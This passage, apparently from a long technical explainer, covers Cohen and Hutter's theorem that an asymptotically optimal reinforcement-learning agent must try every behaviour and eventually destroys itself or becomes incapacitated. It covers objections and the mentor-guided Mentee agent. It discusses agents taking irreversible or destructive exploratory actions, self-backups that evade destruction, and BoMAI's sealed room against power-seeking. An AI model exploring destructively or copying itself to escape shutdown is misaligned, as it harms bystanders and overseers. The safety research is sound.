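- a behaviour $b$, meaning a computable deterministic policy that the agent could follow for a while,
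- a decidable context $C$ that occurs infinitely often,
- a number of steps $k$, and
- a probability $\varepsilon > 0$,

such that following $b$ for $k$ steps from $C$ would make $E$ happen with probability at least $\varepsilon$, independently of earlier attempts. In the example, $b$ is "hold the button down", $C$ is "the agent is at the console", $k$ is 3 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. If the agent returns to the console infinitely often, its destruction is accessible infinitely often.

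If no such combination exists, the event "becomes inaccessible", though it may still be possible. For example, if engineers halved the risk from the button after every visit, the risk would never reach zero, but no fixed $\varepsilon$ would apply to all the visits, so destruction would count as inaccessible (assuming there was no other way to bring it about). A danger that arises only once, like the choice in Heaven or Hell, isn't accessible infinitely often either, so the theorem doesn't imply that an agent will succumb to it.

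### The No Heaven Assumption

The theorem also requires that the true environment never become perfect. Cohen and Hutter call this the No Heaven Assumption. Informally, no sequence of actions has a value that approaches 1, the maximum. In symbols, if $\pi$ is the agent's policy,

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) < 1 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

This means that, from some step on, the agent's value stays below some fixed level short of 1.

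Individual rewards can still reach the maximum infinitely often. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 on nine of every ten steps and 0 on the tenth. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its value never exceeds about 0.94, so the assumption holds. The assumption would fail if the zeros came only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because the value would get arbitrarily close to 1 in the lengthening gaps between them.

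The proof includes this assumption because an agent that is certain of near-maximal reward forever has no reason to keep exploring. Its designers could arrange such rewards and build it to recognize them, so that it could stop exploring. Cohen and Hutter remark that this would amount to freezing its policy.

### The theorem and the meaning of destruction

Suppose that the true environment $\mu$ satisfies the No Heaven Assumption and that $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Then, for every event $E$,

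$$\mathrm{P}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left(E \text{ happens or becomes inaccessible}\right) = 1.$$

The theorem gets its name from the case in which $E$ is the agent's destruction. In that case, either the agent is destroyed, or after some point it no longer gets recognizable opportunities to cause its own destruction with any fixed probability. Cohen and Hutter call an agent in the second condition incapacitated.

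Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot acts in the physical world, where useful things can often also be used for self-destruction. Catt points out that this is true even of a pen, as staff at mental hospitals know. An agent in the physical world that can no longer destroy itself has probably lost most of its other abilities too.

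The theorem doesn't depend on a particular definition of destruction, and its authors deliberately don't give one. They mention two possibilities. An agent could count as destroyed if all its future rewards are 0, or if its future observations and rewards no longer depend on its actions. Catt explains that either definition could mislead, because an event defined this way might become inaccessible for some obscure reason that has little to do with real incapacity. The definitions could also count an agent as destroyed when it arguably wasn't, for example if it had set up a copy of itself to run on another machine before the original stopped receiving rewards.

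The theorem requires only that some set of histories corresponds to what people mean by destruction. Cohen and Hutter show that such a set exists by imagining a particular person at a computer terminal who reads a history and answers whether the agent seems to have been destroyed. The event of destruction consists of all histories in which, at some point, this person would answer yes with probability above 0.9. This set is mathematically well defined, even though nobody could write it out.

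The theorem also applies to welcome events. If the agent keeps getting chances to discover a cheaper source of power, it will eventually either discover one or stop getting those chances. Destruction differs from most events because it usually makes all others unattainable. In the mathematics, the history continues after the agent is destroyed, and the agent keeps choosing actions that no longer have any effect.

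### Why the agent has to try everything

Most of the proof is Cohen and Hutter's Try Everything Lemma. It applies to any behaviour $b$, any decidable context $C$ that occurs infinitely often, and any number of steps $m$. Under the No Heaven Assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, infinitely often follow $b$ for $m$ consecutive steps starting from $C$. Below, a "run" means one complete instance of this, such as holding the button down for three steps after arriving at the console.

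As a child, one of the paper's two authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity and could never settle the question. An agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment has the same problem with every behaviour, however often that behaviour has failed before.

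The hypothetical environment $\nu_{m,n}$ is identical to the true one until the last step of the agent's $n$-th run. From that step onwards, the reward is always 1. With $m = 3$ and $n = 8$, holding the button down has its ordinary effects the first seven times, and the eighth time it makes the reward 1 forever.

This environment is computable because $\mu$ and $b$ are computable and $C$ is decidable, so a program can simulate $\mu$, check whether the agent is in $C$, compare the agent's actions with $b$, and count the runs. The agent's guarantee therefore applies to $\nu_{m,n}$ as well as $\mu$, and the agent cannot use its observations to distinguish the two until it completes the $n$-th run.

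The agent is "on the brink" if it has completed exactly $n-1$ runs and needs only one more step of $b$ to complete another. In the example, this means it has held the button down for three steps on seven occasions and has now been holding it for two. If it is in $\nu_{3,8}$, one more step brings a reward of 1 forever, so the optimal value on the brink is 1.

Suppose the agent had a positive probability of being on the brink infinitely often. In any history where this happens, it never takes the last step, because doing so even once would bring it to $n$ completed runs, and it could never again have completed exactly $n-1$. Its history is therefore equally possible in $\mu$ and in $\nu_{m,n}$. By the No Heaven Assumption, its value eventually stays below some level, say 0.9. But in $\nu_{m,n}$ it could have a value of 1 each time it is on the brink. Its shortfall in $\nu_{m,n}$ is at least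 0.1 infinitely often and so does not converge to zero, which contradicts the guarantee of strong asymptotic optimality. So for every $m$ and $n$, the agent is on the brink only finitely often, with probability 1.

The published proof gives little detail on agents that choose their actions at random. Such an agent might take the last step with a probability of 1 per cent each time, and its value in $\nu_{m,n}$ would then include some value from the chance of reaching heaven. The argument still works, because an agent that kept taking the step with a probability of 1 per cent would eventually take it. In the histories where it never does, the probability that it will ever do so must shrink to zero, and the extra value shrinks to zero too.

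Cohen and Hutter then prove that the number of runs is infinite, by induction on the length of the run. For runs of a single step, suppose the agent only ever pressed the button at the console seven times. After the seventh press, it would be on the brink of an eighth run, one press away, whenever it was at the console. Since it is there infinitely often, it would be on the brink infinitely often without ever completing an eighth run, which has probability zero. By the same reasoning, every other finite total, including none at all, has probability zero. There are only countably many finite totals, so their combined probability is also zero, and the agent presses the button infinitely often with probability 1.

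The same argument applies to holding the button down for two steps. The agent begins to press infinitely often, as just shown. If it held the button down for two steps only seven times in total, every later press would leave it one step away from an eighth two-step run. This would happen infinitely often, so stopping at seven also has probability zero. The three-step result follows from the two-step result in the same way, and so on for a behaviour of any length.

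Lattimore and Hutter used a similar construction in their 2011 proof about deterministic policies. Stochastic policies avoid its result by making long runs ever rarer without stopping them. The lemma shows that a strongly optimal policy must keep making such runs for every behaviour and every recurring context. As Ebtekar and Cohen summarize it, the agent must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, even if some have irreversible effects.

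### Repeated risk

The theorem now follows quickly. If an event never becomes inaccessible, some behaviour brings it about with probability at least $\varepsilon$ from some context that occurs infinitely often. By the lemma, the agent completes infinitely many runs of this behaviour. After $j$ runs,

$$\mathrm{P}(E \text{ has not happened}) \;\le\; (1-\varepsilon)^{j},$$

which goes to zero as $j$ grows. The lemma holds for all combinations of behaviour, context and length at once, because there are only countably many of them. It therefore doesn't matter which combination makes the event accessible in a particular history.

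With a 1 per cent chance of destruction per run, the agent's chance of survival falls to 50 per cent after 69 runs, 37 per cent after 100 and 0.7 per cent after 500. A smaller risk only delays the agent's destruction. If the risk is one in a million per run, its chance of survival still falls to 37 per cent after a million runs.

A strongly optimal agent can make its runs less frequent, but it must still make infinitely many of them, and each carries a risk of at least $\varepsilon$. The risks therefore add up without limit. If they shrank quickly enough, the agent would have some chance of surviving forever.

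This can take an extremely long time. Suppose the agent begins a run at step $t$ with probability $1/t$ and always completes it. It can expect about 14 runs in its first million steps, and its chance of surviving them is about 87 per cent. To expect 100 runs, it would need about $10^{43}$ steps. An agent that explores more often would reach 100 runs much sooner, but the theorem gives no bound on the time in either case.

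### The version for weakly optimal agents

A weakly asymptotically optimal agent can afford mistakes as long as they become a vanishing share of its steps. Cohen and Hutter therefore replace "infinitely often" with "regularly" in describing the agent's opportunities. A context occurs regularly if

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty} \frac{\text{number of steps up to } t \text{ at which } C \text{ occurs}}{t} \;>\; 0,$$

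so that in the long run it takes up at least some fixed fraction of the agent's steps. If the agent is at the console on every hundredth step, the context is regular. If it is there only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the context occurs infinitely often but not regularly.

An event is regularly accessible if it meets the earlier definition with a context that occurs regularly. The second theorem states that, under the No Heaven Assumption, for any given event, with probability 1, a weakly optimal agent makes the event happen or the event stops being regularly accessible. Such an agent could survive endless opportunities to destroy itself if they become rare enough.

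The earlier proof extends easily to behaviours that last one step. If the agent pressed the button only seven times in total, it would be on the brink at every later visit to the console. Suppose it visits on every hundredth step and, in the imagined environment where the eighth press leads to heaven, has a shortfall of at least 0.1 each time. Its average shortfall then remains at least 0.001, which violates weak optimality.

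Cohen and Hutter treat the rest of the proof as identical to the strong version, but the induction for longer behaviours doesn't carry over. The one-step result guarantees that the agent begins to press the button infinitely often, not that it does so regularly. The agent may therefore be about to complete a two-step run at only a vanishing share of its steps, and weak optimality allows it to neglect those steps.

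A small example shows that this gap matters. Let $\gamma = 0.4$, and suppose that the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2, "down" gives 0, and two downs in a row at any time destroy the agent, after which every reward is 0. Consider an agent that plays "down" with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, but never twice in a row, and otherwise plays "up". If it ever observes anything impossible in this environment, it switches permanently to BayesExp, which is weakly optimal. In this environment it never switches, so it survives forever.

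The agent is still weakly optimal in every computable environment. It may miss that a second down leads to heaven, but before the first down that prospect is worth only 0.4, compared with 0.5 for staying with "up". Heaven is worth taking only just after a single down, and those moments become a vanishing share of the agent's steps. If the first down ever began to bring a worthwhile reward for a lasting share of the time, the agent would discover this through its occasional tests. A strongly optimal agent couldn't behave this way, because it must not neglect the second down even at those rare moments.

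The second theorem therefore needs an extra condition when the dangerous behaviour takes several steps, and it is enough for the behaviour to be short compared with the agent's horizon. At the start of a $k$-step run, the prospect of heaven from the last step onwards has a value of at least $\gamma^{k-1}$. If the agent's value eventually stays below some level lower than this, then neglecting the run gives up some value every time the context occurs, and the proof works without induction. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an actual value of 1/2, this covers behaviours of up to 69 steps. The agent in the example also had a policy built around one particular environment. According to Cohen and Hutter, the known agents, including BayesExp and Thompson sampling, satisfy the Try Everything Lemma whether or not the No Heaven Assumption holds.

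### Low regret and the more lenient standard

Researchers already knew that learners designed for low regret fall into traps, and they usually responded by restricting the theory to safer environments. Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, rule out regret guarantees for general MDPs because the agent may enter a state from which it cannot reach the best rewards. They therefore consider only "weakly communicating" MDPs, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that it visits only temporarily whatever it does.

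No learner can guarantee low regret from the start in an environment like Heaven or Hell, which might suggest that the problem lay in that standard. Asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with what it can still achieve, so an agent that was careful around traps might have been able to meet it.

The theorem shows that strong asymptotic optimality leaves no such room when a danger keeps recurring and the No Heaven Assumption holds. The standard penalizes an agent for passing up a reward it could still reach but not for falling into a trap, and a trap and a hidden reward can look exactly alike from the outside. Catt considers the result more substantial than the one about regret because even a much weaker performance guarantee is enough to lead to the agent's destruction or incapacitation.

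The generality of the environments also matters. A button that has done nothing useful a thousand times may work on the next try, so no number of failures can prove it useless. Cohen and Hutter argue that a result limited to finite MDPs would have left open the possibility that the problem would fade as AI improved, as they expect self-driving car crashes to do.

According to *AIXIjs*, Jan Leike had already observed in his 2016 thesis that, in an uncertain environment with traps, an agent can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into them. In a forum post, also titled *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen described the 2020 result as "nothing too surprising" and suggested that it might be useful mainly as something to cite. But the proof identifies conditions under which an agent is certain to fall into a trap, not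 merely at risk of it, and Cohen and Hutter knew of no earlier work that had done this.

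## What the proof assumes, and the objections to it

### Unchanging laws of nature

The proof relies on environments where, for example, a button does nothing for seven presses and then leads to very high reward on the eighth. One objection is that people don't keep jumping off walls in case gravity has stopped working, because they know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. An agent that also knew this could rule out such environments, and it would seem to have no need to try everything.

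Cohen accepts that an agent in a known environment could follow the best policy, but argues that an agent facing more realistic kinds of uncertainty must still choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. For example, a society that feared a catastrophic discovery might slow down research in that field, and would lose whatever else it could have learned from the research.

Two simple environments with fixed laws are enough to show the problem. In both, the agent gets a reward of 1/2 at every step unless it presses a button, which costs it that step's reward. In the jackpot environment, each press has a 1 per cent chance of bringing a reward of 1 forever. In the deadly environment, each press has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, after which every reward is 0. With $\gamma = 0.999$, pressing until the jackpot comes has a value of

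$$\frac{0.999 \times 0.01}{1 - 0.999 \times 0.99} \approx 0.91,$$

so in the jackpot environment the agent ought to press.

To be certain of becoming optimal in the environment with the jackpot, an agent must keep pressing however many times it fails. If it stopped after 459 failed presses, it would miss the jackpot about 1 per cent of the time, which asymptotic optimality rules out. Failed presses look the same in both environments, so the agent also keeps pressing in the deadly one, where it eventually destroys itself with probability 1. Both environments are small MDPs whose laws never change, so the problem is the agent's uncertainty about which one it is in.

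An agent would be safer if it already knew enough to rule out a large reward from a dangerous action. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of trying new food. He doesn't know how much he will like a dish, but he is confident that it won't be poisonous. An agent with a good enough model of the world could explore in the same way, trying things when it is unsure of the reward but sure that they won't cause permanent harm. This is a sound reply to the idea that all exploration is reckless. But the agent needs the model before it can explore this way. Small children don't have one yet, so they need adults to keep them away from traffic and electrical sockets.

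In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a related criticism of AIXI, that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for a system meant to be useful in this one. They note that restricting the class of worlds requires strong additional assumptions, and they mention a milder remedy, choosing a different universal Turing machine to change the prior weights. That would not avoid the theorem, which holds for any weights as long as the agent is guaranteed to become optimal in every world in the class. So the objection succeeds where the agent reliably knows what is harmless, but the agent then gives up its guarantee in the worlds it has ruled out.

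### Settling for Bayes-optimality

AIXI may decide at some point that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable given their result. A reader might ask why they don't simply recommend Bayes-optimal agents.

Genewein and colleagues give a favourable account of how such an agent explores. AIXI has no separate bonus for novelty. It takes actions that are likely to reduce its uncertainty in a useful way because they raise the reward it expects later, and it stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. But it judges both usefulness and certainty by its own beliefs, and it can be nearly certain and wrong. For example, the Bayesian agent that gave up after one failure at step 100 was 99 per cent sure that no reward would ever come.

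Whether a Bayes-optimal agent presses the button depends on its prior. Failed presses are equally likely in the two environments, so they leave the agent's beliefs unchanged, and it either never presses or presses until something happens. If it gives the jackpot environment a weight of $w$ and the deadly one $1-w$, pressing is worth about $0.91w$, compared with 0.5 for leaving the button alone, so it presses if $w$ is above 0.55. An agent with $w = 0.5$ survives in either environment but never finds the jackpot. If an agent with $w = 0.6$ is in the deadly environment, it keeps pressing until it is destroyed, just as an asymptotically optimal agent does.

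Cohen replies that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior, as the work on dogmatic priors showed, so we can say little in general about how much a Bayesian agent will explore or learn. Cohen grants that a Bayesian agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal agent does, but sees no guarantee that the balance will be right.

Better prediction does not provide the missing guarantee, because an agent that never presses the button already predicts its rewards perfectly. It gets 1/2 at every step in both environments. Meulemans and colleagues' main result about behaviour is that, if the truth is among the agents' candidates, each agent's policy is in the long run nearly a best response to its own beliefs. Never pressing satisfies this condition for any $w$ below 0.55, even in the jackpot environment.

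One could also weaken the standard by comparing the agent only with policies too simple to contain the right answer by luck. This might work if the right answer were one of $2^{1000}$ actions, because a policy would need about 1,000 bits to specify it. It fails in Heaven or Hell, where "always take action 1" is about as simple as a policy can be and is perfect in one of the two environments.

Bayes-optimality therefore avoids the theorem's conclusion, but it gives no assurance of safety or good performance to anyone who doesn't already trust the prior.

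### Incapacitated or merely careful

An agent counts as "incapacitated" under the formal condition if its destruction has become inaccessible, although the word suggests a crippled agent. A sensible agent might meet this condition just by locking a dangerous button away.

Locking the button away isn't enough if the agent keeps the key. Unlocking the door, walking to the console and pressing the button is a longer behaviour, and a strongly optimal agent must try that too. The precaution counts only if the agent can't undo it, for example because it has melted down the key and has no means of making another. It would have to do the same for every other way of destroying itself. An agent in the physical world that had done all this would have given up a great many other abilities, so "incapacitated" is a fair description in this case.

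Backups pose a harder case. Genewein and colleagues say that one advantage of digital systems is that they can be copied along with their memories and restored from backups. Suppose an agent keeps adding backups on separate machines, so that their number grows without limit, and can delete only one per step. It could still destroy itself by deleting them all, but the definition of accessibility requires a single number of steps $k$ that is enough on every occasion, and any fixed $k$ eventually becomes too small as the backups multiply. The agent's destruction is then formally inaccessible, although the agent has lost no abilities and is more robust than ever. Cohen and colleagues say that inaccessibility means "roughly" that no actions can cause the event, but in this case the agent's actions can cause it.

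The objection is right that an agent can meet the definition of incapacity by becoming no longer vulnerable to the danger. This is less reassuring for people nearby, because the theorem applies equally to the event that the agent burns down the building, and backing up the agent doesn't protect the building.

### How long destruction takes

The theorem gives a probability of 1 and no date. Suppose an agent takes a 1 per cent risk only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its chance of survival falls to one half after 69 tries, and the 69th try comes at step

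$$2^{69} \approx 6 \times 10^{20}.$$

At a million steps per second, that is about 19 million years away. An agent couldn't become optimal in every environment by exploring only at these steps, since it would miss a reward available only at odd-numbered steps. But the weakly optimal policy that Lattimore and Hutter constructed in 2011 begins its random bursts even less often, so exploration this rare is not absurd.

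Other agents would face a serious risk of destruction much sooner. With the settings given earlier, Kim and Lee's AIQI takes each of its two actions with a probability of at least 1/20,000 at every step. If one of these actions carried a 1 per cent risk of destruction every time it was taken, the agent would have at best an even chance of surviving 1.4 million steps, or 1.4 seconds at the same speed.

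The calculation for doubling intervals also covers only one dangerous behaviour. A strongly optimal agent has to try every behaviour in every context that keeps recurring, and the risks add up. If it had 1,000 behaviours that each carried an independent 1 per cent risk, its chance of surviving one try of each would be about 0.004 per cent.

The theorem puts no time bound on destruction, so it can't be used to predict that a particular agent will be destroyed within its working life. But the guarantee of optimality has no time bound either. An agent that tests a button only at doubling intervals is as slow to discover a jackpot as a danger. Anyone who dismisses destruction after $10^{20}$ steps as too remote to matter should therefore dismiss optimality after $10^{20}$ steps too.

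### Environments that do contain a heaven

The No Heaven Assumption requires that the agent's value stay below some bound less than 1, and this can fail even in environments where the agent often gets no reward. Suppose the reward is 1 from step 2 to step 3, 0 from step 4 to step 7, 1 from step 8 to step 15, and so on, with each stretch twice as long as the one before. Under geometric discounting, the agent's value at the start of each good stretch gets closer to 1 as the stretches lengthen, because the next bad stretch is further away and counts for less. The assumption therefore fails, even though by the end of each bad stretch the agent has received no reward on more than half of its steps. If the reward at step $k$ instead has weight $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$, the value never exceeds 2/3 and the assumption holds.

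However, the proof only needs the agent's value to stay bounded away from 1 when the agent is about to complete another run, which is weaker than the assumption. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value during a bad stretch is at most 0.9, so the argument still covers any danger that keeps recurring in bad stretches. The argument also works separately for each history, so if an agent has a 30 per cent chance of reaching a heaven and staying there, the conclusion still holds in the other 70 per cent of cases.

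According to Cohen and colleagues, even a true heaven would not keep the known agents safe, because they would still try everything. The clearest example is Inq, which *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* says "gets distracted from reward maximization by its inquisitiveness". The formula for Inq's probability of exploring has no term for the reward it is already getting.

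Suppose Inq receives a reward of 1 at every step but gives a weight of 0.01 to the possibility that pressing a certain button would light a lamp. One press then has an expected information gain of about 0.056. If no other one-step action is more informative, and $\eta = 1$, Inq presses the button with a probability of at least 0.056 each time it is at the button, or about once in 18 visits. Avoiding the button gives Inq no evidence about the lamp, so its uncertainty remains. If a press fails to light the lamp, there are still other candidate environments in which the next press will. Inq can therefore keep exploring in heaven, where no better reward is possible, because it explores to gain information.

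This argument would not apply to an agent that recognized heaven and stopped exploring there. Nobody has built such an agent that is also asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. It would be safe only if it reached heaven before it met a fatal danger.

### Keeping exploration inside training

Engineers usually let a system explore in a simulator or a laboratory, where they can reset it after a failure, and then freeze its policy before releasing it. Cohen and colleagues assume an environment that never restarts, so their theorem does not count against this practice. A frozen policy no longer explores, so it can operate near a red button for years without ever pressing it.

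How well this works depends on how closely training resembles the real world. A situation that arises once in 100,000 episodes has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 10,000 training episodes, but the agent would meet it about ten times, on average, in its first million episodes of use. Better simulators would help with some of these cases. But Genewein and colleagues note that experiments on weather, living organisms, economies or societies have to run in real time if nobody can simulate them precisely enough. An experiment on a real economy also cannot be reset, because restoring the agent from a backup would not undo what it had done to the economy.

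In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Shah writes that arguments about AI risk typically involve a system doing something unexpected and bad in a situation nobody has seen before. A fixed policy's training gives little reason to expect it to act safely in such a situation. If the agent instead keeps learning after release, it is again learning in an environment without resets.

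Separating training from use is therefore a good answer for tasks that a simulator can cover, such as most games and some factory work. For other tasks, the agent needs a safe response to situations it doesn't recognize. It could fall back on a simple policy engineers wrote in advance, or hand control to a person. Cohen favours handing over control, and would have agents leave exploration entirely to a person or some other trusted party. Shah agrees at least that a learner that must never make a serious mistake needs a mentor who already knows how to avoid them.

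## Mentee: leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter followed their theorem with Mentee, an agent that doesn't try to become optimal in every environment and never explores on its own. At each step, a mentor chooses the action with probability $\theta$. Otherwise, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. In the long run, Mentee is guaranteed to do at least as well as the mentor.

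The mentor can be a person or a program. It doesn't need to be an expert, because the guarantee holds no matter how badly the mentor performs. But people must trust it not to cause the disaster they fear, so Cohen and Hutter suggest a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery. An existing controller that is safe but mediocre would also work, and Mentee could learn to outperform it.

### What Mentee believes and when it asks

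Mentee keeps two lists of candidates, one for the environment and one for the mentor's policy. Both lists must contain the truth, and both sets of starting weights must have finite entropy. Mentee updates its beliefs about the environment after every step, but it updates its beliefs about the mentor only after steps at which the mentor chose the action:

$$w(\pi \mid h_{<t}) \;\propto\; w(\pi)\prod_{k<t\,:\,\text{mentor chose } a_k}\pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})$$

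Suppose Mentee gives equal weight to a mentor who always turns right at a junction and one who tosses a coin. After the mentor has turned right three times, the weight on the mentor who always turns right is 8/9. Mentee's own right turns don't change this weight.

Mentee uses its model of the mentor to predict what it would see if the mentor took over, and so how much it would learn. It doesn't use the model to choose its own actions. Unlike an imitator, which tries to reproduce the mentor's behaviour, Mentee can find something better.

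*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) had already used a mentor in this way. Its agent, BoMAI, works in a sealed room with a human operator, a setup designed mainly to give it no incentive to seek power outside the room. BoMAI acts in episodes of fixed length and hands a whole episode to the mentor with probability $\min\{1, \eta\,\mathrm{IG}\}$, where $\mathrm{IG}$ is the information it expects to gain from that episode. The squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum, so the probability in episode $i$ cannot stay as high as $1/\sqrt{i}$. BoMAI's expected reward per episode also ends up at least as high as the mentor's. As requests become rarer, many copies of the agent could share one mentor. The journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021),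 describes asking for help as a way to side-step the safe exploration problem.

Mentee has no episodes, so its rule has to consider stretches of mentoring of every length $m$, including those that would have begun $k$ steps ago:

$$\theta(h_{<t}) = \sum_{m \ge 1}\;\sum_{\substack{0 \le k < m \\ k \le t}} \frac{\min\left\{\eta\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m}(h_{<t-k})/m,\; 1\right\}}{m^2(m+1)}$$

The formula closely resembles Inq's, but here $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m}$ is the information Mentee expects to gain about the environment and the mentor if the mentor acts for $m$ steps. Inq instead calculates the gain from the most informative plan it can find. This difference matters for safety because a button that would teach the agent a lot adds nothing to $\theta$ unless Mentee thinks the mentor might press it.

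Mentee is also less likely than Inq to explore for small gains, because the fraction $\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}$ is only a cap in Inq's formula but multiplies the rest of Mentee's. If $\eta = 1$, a three-step stretch with an expected gain of 0.01 nats adds 0.01 to Inq's probability of exploring but only about 0.00009 to Mentee's probability of asking.

In a very simple case, Mentee knows everything except whether the mentor always goes left or always goes right, and it considers both equally likely. Watching the mentor for one step would give it the answer, a gain of 0.69 nats, and watching for longer would add nothing. With $\eta = 1$, Mentee asks on its first step with probability $\theta = 0.39$. If the mentor then acts, $\theta$ falls to 0.04 at the next step and 0.01 at the one after. It stays above zero because the formula still includes stretches that began before Mentee knew the answer.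 Including them gives the agent some chance of completing every stretch, as with Inq.

Uncertainty about probabilities takes much longer to resolve. Cohen and Hutter consider a bandit whose odds the agent doesn't know at all, and show that the expected information gain from one more pull of a lever is roughly inversely proportional to the number of pulls so far. The gain is 0.19 nats for the first pull and about 0.005 nats after 100 pulls, if half of them paid out.

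The rule also does not depend on whether the information is useful. If a mentor sometimes walks round an obstacle clockwise and sometimes anticlockwise, Mentee will use some of the mentor's time to learn how often the mentor goes each way, even if both routes bring the same reward.

### The two guarantees

Write $\pi^{M}$ for Mentee's policy and $\pi^{h}$ for the mentor's. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1,

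$$\theta(h_{<t}) \to 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{\pi^{M}}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^{h}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right] \ge 0.$$

So Mentee asks less and less often, and its value eventually stays at least as high as the mentor's, to within any given margin, and may exceed it. Both theorems assume a bounded horizon, as under geometric discounting.

The first result holds for the same reason that Inq's exploration fades: Mentee asks often only when it expects to learn something, and a prior of finite entropy leaves it a limited amount to learn. Let $\theta_m$ be the single term in the formula for an $m$-step stretch that begins now. The same calculation as for Inq gives

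$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t}\theta_m(h_{<t})^{m+1}\right] \;\le\; \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{m^2(m+1)\,w(\mu)\,w(\pi^{h})}$$

where $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of both sets of beliefs together. The term for each length therefore goes to zero, and so does the total, because long stretches never contribute much.

The bound is looser for an unfamiliar mentor because the prior weight of the mentor's policy, $w(\pi^{h})$, is in the denominator. With 1,024 equally likely environments, 16 equally likely mentor policies and $\eta = 1$, the bound allows an expected 8 million steps at which $\theta_1$ is at least 0.1. For Inq, which has no mentor to learn about, the figure was 710,000. The theorem also doesn't imply that the queries ever end, since a query probability that falls like $1/t$ goes to zero but still produces infinitely many queries. A later agent from Ebtekar and Cohen hands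 control to mentors at random times on a preset schedule, and its guarantee does include a rate of convergence.

The second result follows from a chain of comparisons, where $\pi_\xi$ is the policy Mentee follows when it isn't asking and $\xi$ is its mixture of candidate environments:

$$V^{\pi^{M}}_{\mu} \approx V^{\pi_\xi}_{\mu} \approx V^{\pi_\xi}_{\xi} \ge V^{\pi^{h}}_{\xi} \approx V^{\pi^{h}}_{\mu}$$

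The first step holds because queries become rare, and the second because a Bayesian agent's predictions about its own behaviour become accurate. The inequality holds because $\pi_\xi$ is defined as the policy with the highest value under Mentee's beliefs. The last step depends on the query rule. If Mentee were still wrong about where the mentor's policy would lead, it would expect to learn something by watching the mentor, and $\theta$ would not be close to zero.

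This argument shows that Mentee's predictions become accurate over any fixed number of steps. Getting from accurate predictions to accurate values requires the bounded horizon, which ensures that some fixed number of steps covers nearly all the reward that counts. The proof that $\theta$ goes to zero doesn't use the bounded horizon.

The destruction theorem does not apply to Mentee, because Mentee only has to learn what the mentor's policy would lead to. If the mentor never presses a button, Mentee can leave it alone forever and still satisfy both guarantees. However, it may miss rewards that the mentor never finds. Cohen and Hutter knew of no stronger guarantee than matching a mentor that would hold in general computable environments without dooming the agent, and they suggested looking for one.

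For finite MDPs, Kosoy had already proved the stronger result that an agent can perform nearly optimally with an advisor who only sometimes takes the best action. But Kosoy's agent relies on knowing what the advisor might do in each state, which it can learn because there are finitely many states. In a general environment, the agent's history is never the same twice, so it can't learn this the same way.

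Kosoy also measures regret from the starting state, while Mentee's guarantee compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current state. This guarantee allows catastrophic errors as long as the agent does well afterwards, so Plaut and colleagues put it in the same category as asymptotic optimality.

### A test on a grid with traps

Cohen and Hutter tested Mentee in AIXIjs, the software used for the earlier comparison of Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling. That comparison had no traps, but in this test each cell of a 10-by-10 grid contained a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that entered a trap got a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

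Mentee assumed that, in each cell, the mentor chooses at random from some set of directions. There are 15 possible sets per cell and so $15^{100}$ possible policies, but Mentee could handle them by keeping separate beliefs for each cell. It planned six steps ahead using 1,200 simulated futures, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.1$.

Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and its mentor. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7 ± 2.5% of its steps. The three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's query rate fell slowly, and the approximate planner made it slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away.

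It's unsurprising that Mentee beat the other three agents, because its mentor knew where the traps were. An explorer without that help that enters ten unknown cells, each with a 0.2 chance of a trap, avoids every trap only 11 per cent of the time. Mentee's win over the mentor is more informative, because it shows that Mentee learned where the dispensers were without copying the mentor's wandering. Still, a random walker is easy to beat, and the mentor's policy fitted Mentee's list of candidates exactly.

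The test is also little evidence about the risks Mentee takes when it isn't asking the mentor. Mentee began by treating each cell as equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. With those odds, the possible trap in an unknown cell contributes −7.5 to the expected immediate reward and the possible dispenser only about +0.19, so an agent that maximizes expected reward would stay out of such cells even without a mentor. A plain Bayes-optimal agent would have been a useful comparison, since it would probably have avoided the traps too, though it might never have found a dispenser. The experiment is good evidence that a computer can run an approximation of Mentee and that the mentor can lead it to rewards it would be too cautious to look for, but weak evidence that Mentee would be safe where the dangers are less obvious to it.

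### What can still go wrong

Cohen and Hutter write that there is "no guarantee of the agent's safety on the whole". Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor's actions, but Mentee may destroy itself while exploiting a wrong belief.

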